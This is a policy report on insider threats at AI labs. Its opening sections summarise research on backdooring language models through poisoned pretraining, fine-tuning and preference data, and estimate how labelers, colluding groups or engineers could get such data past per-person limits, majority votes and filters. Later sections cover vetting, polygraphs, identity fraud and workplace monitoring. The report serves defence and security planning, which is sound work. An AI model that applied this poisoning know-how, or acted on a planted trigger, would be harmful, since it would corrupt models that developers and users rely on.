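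The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. They considered an increase of 50 on their scale noticeable damage, and the poisoned models ended training with increases above 200.

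The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If an attack required poisoning 0.1 percent of that data, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may roughly offset the dilution from the extra clean text.

They then checked whether the result depended on gibberish by making a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, the number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the share did.

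The experiments most relevant to labelers are on fine-tuning, the later training on examples of good answers. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained without poisoned data. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

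### Poisoned human feedback

Many labelers only rank answers. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr studied whether someone could plant a backdoor by poisoning those rankings. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the attack targeted the data used to train a second model, which learns to predict people's preferences. Also in 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned written examples instead of rankings, and needed as few as 100 to make a smaller language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

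By 2024 there was more evidence on both kinds of data. Fu and colleagues built a set of tests for poisoned preferences and again found that attacks were feasible. Their tests included direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the model on people's choices without a second model. Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning.

These studies show that poisoned feedback is a credible threat, but not how many bad rankings an attacker would need at a large company. Most give the percentage of poisoned data instead of the number of examples, and none tested what happens as the amount of clean data changes. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues tested this, but with written answers rather than rankings.

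Rankings may be harder to poison than written answers. Someone who writes an answer chooses every word the model will imitate, while someone who ranks two answers can only pick between texts a model has already produced. Under the standard method, that choice also reaches the final model only indirectly, mixed with everyone else's. This argument is based on how the training works, and it is worth testing directly.

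### From small models to frontier models

The figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to hold for corrupting a leading commercial model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters and had only gone through pretraining. Models that people use go through much more training after that, and the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive it. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

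Earlier studies give mixed evidence on whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors persisted, but they tested only models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found the same year that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had inserted the backdoors after pretraining. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at speeds the researchers could not explain with only three comparisons.

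The behaviors were also simple. Producing gibberish or switching to German is easy to measure but would be of little use to a hostile government. A more worrying backdoor might lead an AI agent to take a harmful action in one specific situation. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behavior would require more examples.

Filtering might remove much of the poisoned data before training starts. The gibberish documents looked nothing like ordinary text, and the poisoned fine-tuning examples contained openly harmful answers, so a reviewer or an automated filter would have a decent chance of catching them. The researchers also point out that an attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples in advance, while the company can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. This advantage is probably smaller against engineers, some of whom write the filters.

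### How much harm each role could do

These results weaken one of the simpler defenses against malicious labelers, limiting each person's share of the data. If the number of bad examples matters more than their percentage, a labeler who supplies only 0.25% of a 100,000-example dataset could still supply 250 bad ones.

One labeler could easily write 250 examples. The Next Web's figures for Anthropic's contractors work out to about 2,700 chats per person over eleven months. Many of those chats probably never became training data, and nobody knows whether 250 examples would be enough in a commercial model's later training. For a lone labeler, getting the examples past reviewers repeatedly, on tasks that someone else assigns, would be harder than writing them. A labeler who only ranks answers has even less influence, especially if the company collects several opinions on each pair.

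A colluding group can get around a limit on how much each person contributes. If a vendor accepts at most 50 examples from each account, five people can supply 250, and so can one person with five accounts. Having several people judge each comparison protects better against collusion. Suppose 5 percent of labelers are colluding, and the company assigns three people at random to each comparison and uses the majority vote. The group would hold at least two of the three votes on about 0.7 percent of comparisons. In a set of 100,000, that is about 725, compared with 5,000 if one person judged each pair, though 725 bad rankings might still do harm.

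Red-teamers whose transcripts go back into training could do the same damage as labelers. They could also steal dangerous answers the model gave them, or find a serious weakness and not report it. A company would have trouble noticing an unreported weakness.

An engineer who can write data in bulk could add thousands of poisoned examples as easily as 250, without accomplices, and may also be able to loosen the filter that should remove them. The number of examples needed to poison a model therefore hardly affects the risk from engineers, though it matters a lot for the risk from labelers.

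| | Could steal | Could alter | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler | Assigned items and the model's answers | Examples they write, and rankings to a lesser degree | Experiments on small models |
| Colluding labelers | The same, through more accounts | Enough examples to defeat a limit per person, and some majority votes | Inference from the same experiments |
| Red-teamer | Dangerous answers, and weaknesses they do not report | Examples, if their transcripts go back into training | Inference from their access |
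| Engineer or researcher | Designs and code, and in fewer cases weights | Data in bulk, filters, training code and safeguards | Ding's conviction and ByteDance's allegations |

No confirmed case of a labeler deliberately poisoning a frontier model seems to be widely known. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and a vendor that finds a batch of bad examples may drop the worker for carelessness. Ding left a trail in Google's logs, and the ByteDance intern allegedly broke something his colleagues were trying to use. Poisoning by a labeler might leave neither kind of sign.

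## Vetting before access

An AI company might never notice that a dataset has been poisoned, so it has good reason to be careful about whom it gives access to its datasets. The US government has spent decades deciding whom to trust with its secrets, and proposals for AI companies borrow heavily from its procedure. The procedure is slow, and it establishes facts about a person's past better than it predicts whether that person will betray the government's trust.

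### How a clearance works

The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence helps set, require federal agencies to begin by rating every position for risk and sensitivity. The rating determines how thorough the investigation will be. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the new three-tier system. Jobs that need Secret information fall in the moderate tier, and those that need Top Secret information fall in the high tier.

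A person or company needs a sponsor to apply for a security clearance, either a government agency or a contractor whose classified work requires the access. An AI lab with no classified work therefore can't get clearances for its engineers. A 1995 executive order also limits clearances to US citizens, although agencies can occasionally give a foreign expert narrower access.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental illness. Lying on it is a federal crime. The government has used the same three vetting forms for over 30 years and has only begun to replace them, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. In the spring of 2026 investigators rejected 2.9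 percent of the cases that agencies sent them, often over missing fingerprints or incomplete paperwork. Rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

Investigators check the answers against police, court, credit and citizenship records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, which makes the investigation much more expensive. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95 percent of federal investigations, charges agencies $12 for a credit check and $10 for an FBI fingerprint check, but $424 for an interview with one acquaintance and $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant (DCSA, 2025).

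An adjudicator then applies Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the use of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, unpaid debts count against an applicant, but less so if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the applicant is paying them off.

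The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person, including how long ago something happened and how likely it is to happen again. If doubt remains, SEAD-4 requires the adjudicator to resolve it in favor of national security by refusing clearance, so a refusal doesn't mean the government thinks someone is a spy.

Most people start work before all this is finished. Once the most informative record checks come back, an agency can make a preliminary determination that lets the person start and may include temporary access to classified information. About 80 percent of workers don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. In spring 2026 the preliminary determination took an average of 11 days in the moderate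 tier and 24 in the high tier. Many newcomers therefore start work after only a check of forms, fingerprints and databases, and the interviews happen later.

An applicant can contest a refusal. An employee of a defense contractor gets a written statement of the government's reasons and can answer in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The losing side can then go to an appeal board. Courts rarely review the merits of the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the merits of these decisions to the executive branch.

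### What it costs and how long it takes

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, price to agencies outside the Defense Department | $455 | $5,890 |
| Investigation and adjudication, price to the Defense Department | $735 | $6,240 |
| Average wait, all types of worker, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Average wait, defense contractors, all cases, April to June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

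The prices are DCSA's standard rates from October 1, 2026. Inquiries abroad add $990, a charge that would apply to many AI researchers if they were investigated to this standard.

The first row of waiting times comes from the Performance Accountability Council, and the second from DCSA figures that the trade site ClearanceJobs (2026) reported. The rows differ partly because the government-wide average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. It also includes a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, and their average waits are quite different from those of contractors.

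An AI company should probably look at the contractor figures. For Top Secret, the paperwork took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126, so the longest stage began after the investigation ended. A red-teamer on a six-month contract would have left before the average Secret clearance was granted.

Older figures on how long vetting takes may be unreliable. When GAO checked seven agencies' timeliness statistics against their case records for part of 2024, it found 86 percent of them inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. Most errors came from a calculation method that didn't follow official guidance, and much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials say they corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward.

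### What vetting can predict

Because most known insiders turned after joining, a background check would usually have had to predict a decision that they had not yet made.

Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph, or lie detector, which at least lets them ask about things that aren't in any record. The machine measures heart rate and other bodily responses while the person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the answers are true. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee of scientists reviewed the evidence on polygraphs, particularly for screening employees at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

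The committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, in all of which examiners asked about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In people who hadn't trained to beat the test, the polygraph distinguished lies from the truth much better than chance, but made plenty of mistakes. The committee thought it was almost certainly less accurate for screening, because the questions are vaguer. Someone asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not be sure what counts. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying.

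The committee then worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, took a test more accurate than the committee had reason to expect. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person.

Examiners have to decide how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails. If they set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, about 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people, will also fail. About one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail will be a spy. If the examiners raise the threshold until only 39 loyal employees fail, about one in 20 of the people who fail will be a spy, but eight of the ten spies will pass.

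The cause is the low base rate, the small share of spies among the people tested. With the low threshold, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees fail, so a spy is five times as likely to fail. But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy in the workforce, so there are still about 200 for every spy among those who fail. To catch eight spies with only eight false alarms, the test would have to fail 0.08 percent of loyal employees instead of 16 percent, a 200-fold improvement. If the workforce contained one spy instead of ten, there would be about ten times as many false alarms for each spy caught.

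The same arithmetic applies to any check that looks for something rare, including an interview or a questionnaire. False alarms matter less when a second, more accurate test can sort them out, as often happens in medicine. The committee knew of no such test to follow a polygraph. At DCSA's prices, an in-depth interview with each of the 1,606 people would cost about $1.8 million. A large agency could afford that, but a spy who lied to the polygraph examiner would presumably lie to the interviewer too.

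The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said agencies that used it anyway should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for punishment. The Department of Energy later cut its testing program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

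### Ames and the polygraph

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985, including the identities of the CIA's sources there. He passed two polygraphs before his arrest in 1994. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the case that year and reconstructed both tests.

During a polygraph in May 1986, Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that he worried about being approached in Rome, where he was about to be posted. The examiner went through the questions again, decided he was truthful and described him as "bright [and] direct". FBI examiners who looked at the charts in 1993 thought the first reaction had never been resolved. They also saw signs of deception on questions about disclosing classified material.

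By Ames's next polygraph test, in April 1991, the CIA already had doubts about his finances. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and colleagues told investigators that he lived far beyond his salary. Investigators sent their findings to the security office on the day of the test, but the examiner didn't have them. Ames showed no reaction when asked whether he worked for a foreign service. He reacted to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners, but eventually passed. The CIA's inspector general criticized the polygraph office for passing him both times, according to *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, a Deseret News article about a draft report.

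The polygraph was only partly to blame for this. It picked up a reaction in 1986, but the examiner accepted a plausible explanation from a man whose job involved giving such explanations. Examiners have to accept most explanations, though, because most people who react are innocent.

The hunt for the source of the CIA's losses also produced a false alarm. In 1988 investigators turned to another officer, who had trouble with routine polygraphs and was spending well beyond a CIA salary. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the losses that Ames had caused. The CIA still took away the officer's access to sensitive operations. An agency that failed 1,606 people on a polygraph would have to deal with many cases like this one.

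### Psychological tests

*An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a PERSEREC study, concluded that it would be premature for the Defense Department to give all its applicants a psychological test. Such a test might identify people who are likely to carry out an insider attack before they have done anything wrong. The study was based on a review of published research and interviews with nine specialists.

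Researchers have found solid evidence that personality is related to insider attacks. Narcissism came up repeatedly, as did a tendency toward anger and grievance. But the link is probably weak on average, and most people with these traits never attack their employer. Much of the evidence also comes from assessing people after they have been caught.

Applicants can also fake their answers. Baweja and colleagues cite research in which 24 to 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distorted their responses to look better, and an infiltrator would have a stronger motive than most. A clinician could instead interview and score each applicant, but this takes at least three hours per person. Baweja and colleagues recommend testing only people in the highest-risk jobs, and assessing employees again if a colleague or supervisor raises a concern. More screening could also damage morale and discourage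 people from getting treatment for mental illness, which would be bad for them and for security.

### Deterrence and debt

Defenders of vetting can accept most of this and still want to keep it, because prediction is not its only use. The National Research Council itself thought that polygraph screening probably deters some violations, discourages some unsuitable people from applying, and leads others to admit things they have done. Ames, who had not taken a polygraph since 1976, later remarked that he might not have decided to spy in 1985 if he had known he would have to take one the following year. A convicted spy has reasons to share the blame with his employer, but the remark is plausible.

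The polygraph deters people only if they believe it works. The council noted that this belief can also make managers careless about other protections, so an organization would do best if employees trusted the test but security officers did not. That seems hard to arrange, especially in a company with many engineers who can read the research.

Vetting can also turn up facts, such as a gambling debt or a secret affair, that don't make an employee disloyal but that a recruiter or blackmailer could use against them. Once the employer knows, the threat of exposure loses much of its force, and the employer can give someone in debt a less sensitive job until the debt is paid. The benefit is limited, since greed seems to have driven more of the known insiders than debt did.

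Sudden wealth would have been a better clue in Ames's case. He spent at least $1.4 million during the years he was spying, while his take-home pay totaled about $336,000. He expected someone to ask about his house and had a notarized letter prepared that presented it as a gift from his mother-in-law, but he said nobody ever asked.

### Checking that applicants are who they claim to be

Confirming identity may be the most valuable part of vetting for a company that hires people it never meets. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for the state. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired one of them as a software engineer for its internal AI team.

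KnowBe4 hired a man who was using a real American's identity, so his background check came back clean. He had sat through four video interviews, and his face matched the AI-altered photo on his application. The company noticed only when the laptop it had sent him started loading malware. KnowBe4 said he had not reached any of its data.

The company needed evidence that the man on the screen was the American he claimed to be. A more thorough investigation of character would only have confirmed that the American was honest. An employer can verify identity by meeting new hires in person, matching their faces or fingerprints to reliable records, and handing over the laptop instead of mailing it. These checks also avoid much of the base-rate problem, because a second check can usually resolve a false alarm about identity in a day, while none can settle whether someone will be loyal.

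The laptop is a weak point in the scheme because it has to go to an address in the right country. Christina Chapman kept dozens of company laptops running at her home in Arizona so that overseas workers would seem to be logging in from the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, she helped them get jobs at more than 300 companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

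Identity checks can still fail if the applicant is real but someone else does the work. Minh Vong, an American citizen in Maryland, got software jobs at 13 companies under his own name and let a man in China, whom prosecutors believe to be North Korean, do them. One of the jobs was on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong could have passed a fingerprint check. A company would be more likely to discover such an arrangement by requiring people to come in occasionally or by checking where its laptops connect from.

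### What a private employer may do

An AI company that wanted to copy the government's methods would run into laws that restrict private employers far more than they restrict the government. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an applicant take a lie detector test. Before it passed, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences at work after wrongly failing polygraphs, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). The act exempts government agencies and makes a few exceptions for private employers, including security guard firms, companies that handle controlled drugs, and some contractors on defense and intelligence work.

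An ordinary company can ask an employee to take a polygraph when it is investigating a specific loss, if the employee had access and the company has reasonable grounds for suspicion. It can't fire someone based on the result alone. These limits fit the evidence fairly well, since the National Research Council found that polygraphs work better for investigating specific incidents than for general screening. If a lab's weights were copied, it could ask to test a suspect, but it couldn't test everyone it hired.

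Federal disability law also restricts psychological tests, because it prohibits medical examinations before a job offer and a test designed to diagnose mental illness can count as one. Debt is easier to look into. California bars most employers from using credit reports in hiring, but it makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, and that exception would probably cover most engineers at an AI lab.

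The rules on citizenship and national origin matter more to AI companies because many of their researchers come from abroad. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer with four or more workers generally may not reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The main exception is when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A defense contractor can therefore require citizenship for a job that needs a clearance, but a lab can't do so just because it thinks citizens are safer.

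People on temporary work visas lack that protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still bans discrimination against them by national origin. Turning away all Chinese applicants would break that law unless a national security requirement in a statute or executive order covered the job.

Just Security suggests that labs adapt SEAD-4 for their most sensitive roles and weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. A lab could do this lawfully if it asked everyone in the role the same questions and judged people by what they had done. The foreign influence guideline would be the hardest to adapt because it treats close relatives abroad as a possible source of pressure. An employer that gave much weight to relatives in China would mostly turn away people born there.

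### The dispute over disclosure

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, so the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to much of their hiring. The act covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. An employer that buys one from an outside firm has to disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. Employers who do their own research have fewer duties, though they generally have to share any public records they find.

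Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". An innocent applicant who reads such a report learns why a company hesitated, but a foreign agent and whoever sent the agent learn which part of the cover story failed. The report might also expose a confidential source. If outside firms know that applicants can read their reports, they may leave out the most useful information.

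The first privacy concern is that background reports contain mistakes, such as records belonging to someone with a similar name and old or false accusations. The applicant is often the only person who can recognize the error. Mistakes in reports about foreign influence will mainly affect immigrants and their children. Someone rejected over a cousin's supposed government job can't explain that the cousin is a dentist without knowing that the report mentioned the cousin. If several labs buy reports from the same firm, one mistake could keep a researcher out of most of the industry.

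California's legislature had another reason for letting people see their own background reports. Identity theft can go unnoticed for years, and a person who reads their report may find out that someone has been using their name. The North Korean cases make this reason more persuasive.

Lyons's objection is strongest for applicants, because the California law exempts reports that an employer orders when it suspects an employee of wrongdoing. A lab investigating someone like Linwei Ding would not have had to warn him. For applicants, Just Security proposes that Congress override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else. The override would help less than it appears to, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires an employer to get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report from an outside firm, and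 to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

The other proposal is for the government to do the checking. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, and listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help they might offer. The agencies could keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation. This resolves Lyons's concern about sources, and the government has records that no private firm can buy. But the person being vetted would know even less than under a private check. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance gets a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. An AI researcher should have at least those protections before losing a job over a secret recommendation.

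## Monitoring after hiring

Because most known insiders became threats after they were hired, government programs keep checking people who already have access. They search records, ask colleagues to report worrying behavior, and log what people do on their computers. Some nuclear workers also see a doctor and a psychologist every year.

### Continuous vetting

The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten (Vergun, *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*). Continuous vetting has replaced nearly all of these reinvestigations under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors still have to update their questionnaire every five years (DCSA, 2026).

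DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated searches of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and of public records. A privacy notice from ODNI, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, also lists foreign travel and commercial databases. In February, DCSA (2026) began enrolling more contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps people's fingerprints and reports any new arrest.

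When a search produces an alert, staff first check that it is about the right person and serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether to help the person deal with the problem or to suspend or revoke the clearance. If an alert suggests an imminent and serious threat, ODNI requires the agency to act at once. One early alert was about a warrant for attempted murder and assault. According to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), DCSA learned of it five and a half years before the employee's next scheduled check.

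By December 2024 DCSA had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders, its director told reporters (Defense One, 2025). The rest of the workforce is behind schedule. The Performance Accountability Council reported that in the spring of 2026 agencies had enrolled 78 percent of everyone they vet, but only 54 percent of "public trust" staff, whose misconduct could damage confidence in the government without harming national security. According to GAO, the council expected in January 2025 to finish enrolling that group by October. The council now rates its progress on managing risk as "Poor". National security staff are still on an interim version of the system, and the council expects the full version in fiscal year 2028.

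Searching the records has turned out to be easier than dealing with the alerts the searches produce. The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. Staff rated 92 percent of them low risk, but the 2 percent they rated high risk still came to about 10,000 alerts.

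These delays affect people who have done nothing wrong. An unresolved alert can stop a contractor's employee from moving to a new program, and ClearanceJobs reports that employers have no reliable estimate of when DCSA will resolve it. DCSA sometimes can't reach the person, who may have changed jobs since the last contact.

An AI company could buy a limited version of the government's monitoring from firms that track court and credit records, if its employees consented. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog, puts the government's rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would get about 57 alerts a quarter, and someone would have to assess the significance of each divorce or unpaid bill. The company would not have the government's terrorism and travel data, and it would find few comparable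 records for labelers in other countries. These databases also don't record grudges against an employer, the usual motive for sabotage.

### Nuclear reliability programs

People who work with nuclear weapons, or with large amounts of the material used to make them, face much closer monitoring. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) requires the department's highest clearance and then a new certification every year. Each year a supervisor reviews the person's behavior, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them, and a security specialist reviews their file. They take a written psychological test when they join and every third year after that. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must arrive for each test within two hours of being notified.

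Workers must report any physical or mental condition that requires treatment, and see the program's medical staff before returning from five or more days of sick leave. They must also report signs of unreliability in each other. The signs listed for supervisors include deceit, repeated absence, money trouble, hostility toward colleagues, and unusual stress. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately take them off sensitive duties.

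The department treats this temporary removal as a precaution, and it is not in itself a reason to cut the worker's pay or benefits. The worker gets written notice within five business days. If a manager later revokes the certification, the worker is told why and can seek a review. These protections probably also help security, because a supervisor is more likely to act on a mild concern if doing so will not cost a colleague a month's wages.

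Such a program is expensive and intrusive, and even the nuclear industry is trying to reduce its own monitoring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes less frequent random drug and alcohol testing for most employees of civilian plants, while keeping the current rate for those in critical safety and security jobs. Disability law also generally lets an employer require a medical examination of a current employee only when the job makes it necessary, so an AI company would find it hard to defend yearly psychological interviews for its whole research staff.

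AI labs could easily copy one rule from the Energy Department's program. Before putting a job in the program, a manager must look for physical or administrative controls that would make enrollment unnecessary, and use them if practicable. If a lab can arrange the work so that an engineer never has access to the model weights, it has less reason to ask about the engineer's health.

### What colleagues report

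Both kinds of program depend on people speaking up. Continuous vetting does too, since many problems never reach a database, and DCSA encourages people to report their own. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, tested how often employees report something suspicious. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes how they posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area.

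Each employee was to get three messages modeled on real ones from foreign adversaries, each more openly suspicious than the last. Employees reported no more than 39 percent of incidents. The psychologists then asked both those who had reported and those who hadn't to do an hour-long interview and answer a 109-item questionnaire. The two groups differed in their attitudes and intentions, but MITRE's public summary does not detail the reasons.

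Some of the employees may have ignored the messages as spam, which is different from recognizing a foreign recruiter and keeping quiet. The evidence also comes from a single company. But a message from a stranger should be among the easiest things to report, because reporting it doesn't get a friend into trouble. Employees could well be less likely to report a colleague who drinks too much or talks about revenge.

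If each witness had a 39 percent chance of reporting and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent with two witnesses and 77 percent with three. Real witnesses do not decide independently. Each may assume that another has already reported, and all of them may know that no one acted on the last complaint.

### Hasan and Ivins

Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. The FBI-led terrorism task force in San Diego also had his emails to a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

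Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why nobody stopped him. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Detailed personal files stayed at each base, and the Army destroyed them when an officer moved on. The evaluations that followed Hasan to his next post were all positive, although he was bad at his job. His superiors at Walter Reed, the Army hospital where he worked, knew he would soon transfer to Fort Hood, where other people would have to deal with him. Some officers also worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination.

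The San Diego task force wanted an investigation, but its Washington counterpart had jurisdiction and thought the case less urgent. Neither office was watching Hasan's later messages, because each believed the other was. A Defense Department official in Washington read Hasan's positive evaluations, decided the emails were part of a research project, and did not tell his superiors about them. Nobody interviewed Hasan or his colleagues.

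Bruce Ivins worked with anthrax at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he alone mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Whether or not he was guilty, the laboratory had good reason to worry about him. In 2000 he told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman. The counselor alerted her clinic, his psychiatrist and the police, but he kept his access to anthrax.

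In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who had reviewed Ivins's medical records reported that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. The Army could have found most of that history by asking for the records. As with Hasan, the information was divided, because the people who treated Ivins knew about his threats, while the people who controlled his access knew him mainly as a productive and somewhat eccentric scientist.

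In both cases, someone needed the authority and time to piece together the available information. More data would not have helped much. AI companies may have the same problem with labelers, since a vendor that drops someone for suspicious work has little reason to tell the lab or the next vendor. A shared list of suspects would be one answer, but a mistaken entry could shut an innocent person out of the work, as a bad background report can.

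The officers had reason to fear discriminating against Hasan, because suspicion of Muslim soldiers would have fallen on thousands of loyal people. They could have reported what he said and did without mentioning his religion. But this approach fails if coworkers don't report what they hear. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported this, though the rules required them to report suspicious behavior. Mobley was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

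### Watching computers

Software can record behavior that colleagues miss. After Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of government documents in 2010, President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programs. Agencies with classified networks must now be able to record a user's keystrokes and screen, read email and chat, and keep copies of files. Some of the software applies fixed rules, such as flagging anyone who copies more than a certain number of files. Other software flags activity that is unusual compared with the person's past behavior or with that of colleagues in similar jobs.

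As with polygraph screening, most alarms will be false because theft is rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees who each work 250 days a year, and its software wrongly flags one employee's workday in 1,000. The software would raise about 1,250 false alarms a year. If one employee is stealing and the software flags ten of that person's days, then about one alarm in 126 is real. If each alarm takes two hours to review, reviewing them all would take one full-time analyst more than a year. The lab could set a higher threshold, but then a patient thief who copies a few files a day might never trigger an alarm.

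People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and set off several detectors. According to Bunn and Sagan, no one checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards' cameras for checking them had been broken for months.

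### What AI companies could log

For AI companies, the most useful records are probably those of what people do to the model. A company can log queries to unreleased models without recording the rest of a worker's screen. It could detect misuse like that of the Anthropic API key by comparing the models each account calls with that account's assignments.

The content of the queries is harder to judge. A red-teamer may spend all day asking about nerve agents, so software that flags dangerous questions would mostly flag people doing their jobs. Queries unrelated to the assigned test, or a sudden jump in volume, would be better warning signs. Another model can read the logs cheaply, as Anthropic's model did with its contractors' chats, but people still have to judge what it flags.

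Companies should also record who wrote or ranked each training example, and keep the record after the person leaves. If a labeler later turned out to be hostile, the company could then find all of that person's work and retrain without it. The record alone would rarely show that an example was malicious.

Some employers already watch data workers much more broadly. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the staff who train its chatbot, Grok, to install a tracking program called Hubstaff. Those without a company laptop were told to install it on their own computers. The program could log the websites and applications they used during working hours and take screenshots. After some workers objected, xAI let those who had asked for a company laptop wait until it arrived before installing the program.

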